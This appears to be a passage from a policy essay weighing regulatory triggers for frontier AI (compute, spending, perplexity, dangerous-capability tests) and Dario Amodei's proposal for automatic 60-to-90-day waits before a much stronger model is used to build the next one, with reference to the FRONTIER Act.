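| Computing power used in training | Records of chip use | More efficient training, or more computing while the model answers |
| A company's spending on AI | Audited accounts | A frugal developer, or a cheap modification of an existing model |
| Perplexity | The model's score on new text | More reinforcement learning |
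| Tests of dangerous abilities | The results, given access to the model | Testers who fail to draw out what the model can do |

Kaplan's objection is persuasive against using perplexity alone to decide whether a developer must stop, but it matters less if the consequence is mild. A trigger that wrongly requires an extra review wastes a few weeks, so lawmakers could use several imperfect triggers and act on the first one met. A developer would find it difficult to avoid all four at once. The FRONTIER Act already closes one of the gaps, because its count of computing power includes reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as original training.

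If AI companies set their own limits and revise them by agreement among themselves, outsiders will expect the next limit to move whenever a leading company approaches it. To be believed, the companies would need to publish in advance how they would revise a limit and let someone else run the measurement.

### Waits that end by themselves

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published on November 30. Besides outside testing and government power to block risky training, he wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would end automatically, without anyone having to vote or lift an order.

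A developer can plan for such a wait and estimate its cost. If it produced a much stronger model every six months, then for between a third and a half of the year it could not use its best model for this work, though it could keep using older ones. Officials could not quietly turn the wait into a ban, and a company would have little reason to lobby to end it early, since it would soon end anyway.

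David Sacks, the former AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. That complaint applies better to the testing requirements, which large companies can more easily afford, than to the wait, because holding back the strongest models gives weaker rivals time to catch up.

The wait is only useful if people use the time. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, while its smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A wait before release or internal use could achieve more if outside testers had access from the first day, because they could give the commerce secretary the evidence needed for a final order under the FRONTIER Act. If they found nothing alarming, the developer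 could go ahead on its planned date.

Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities, but this is an experiment it can drop at any time. A legal version would have to define "much stronger", which is again the problem of choosing a trigger. Developers who judged their own models could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, so the law would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.
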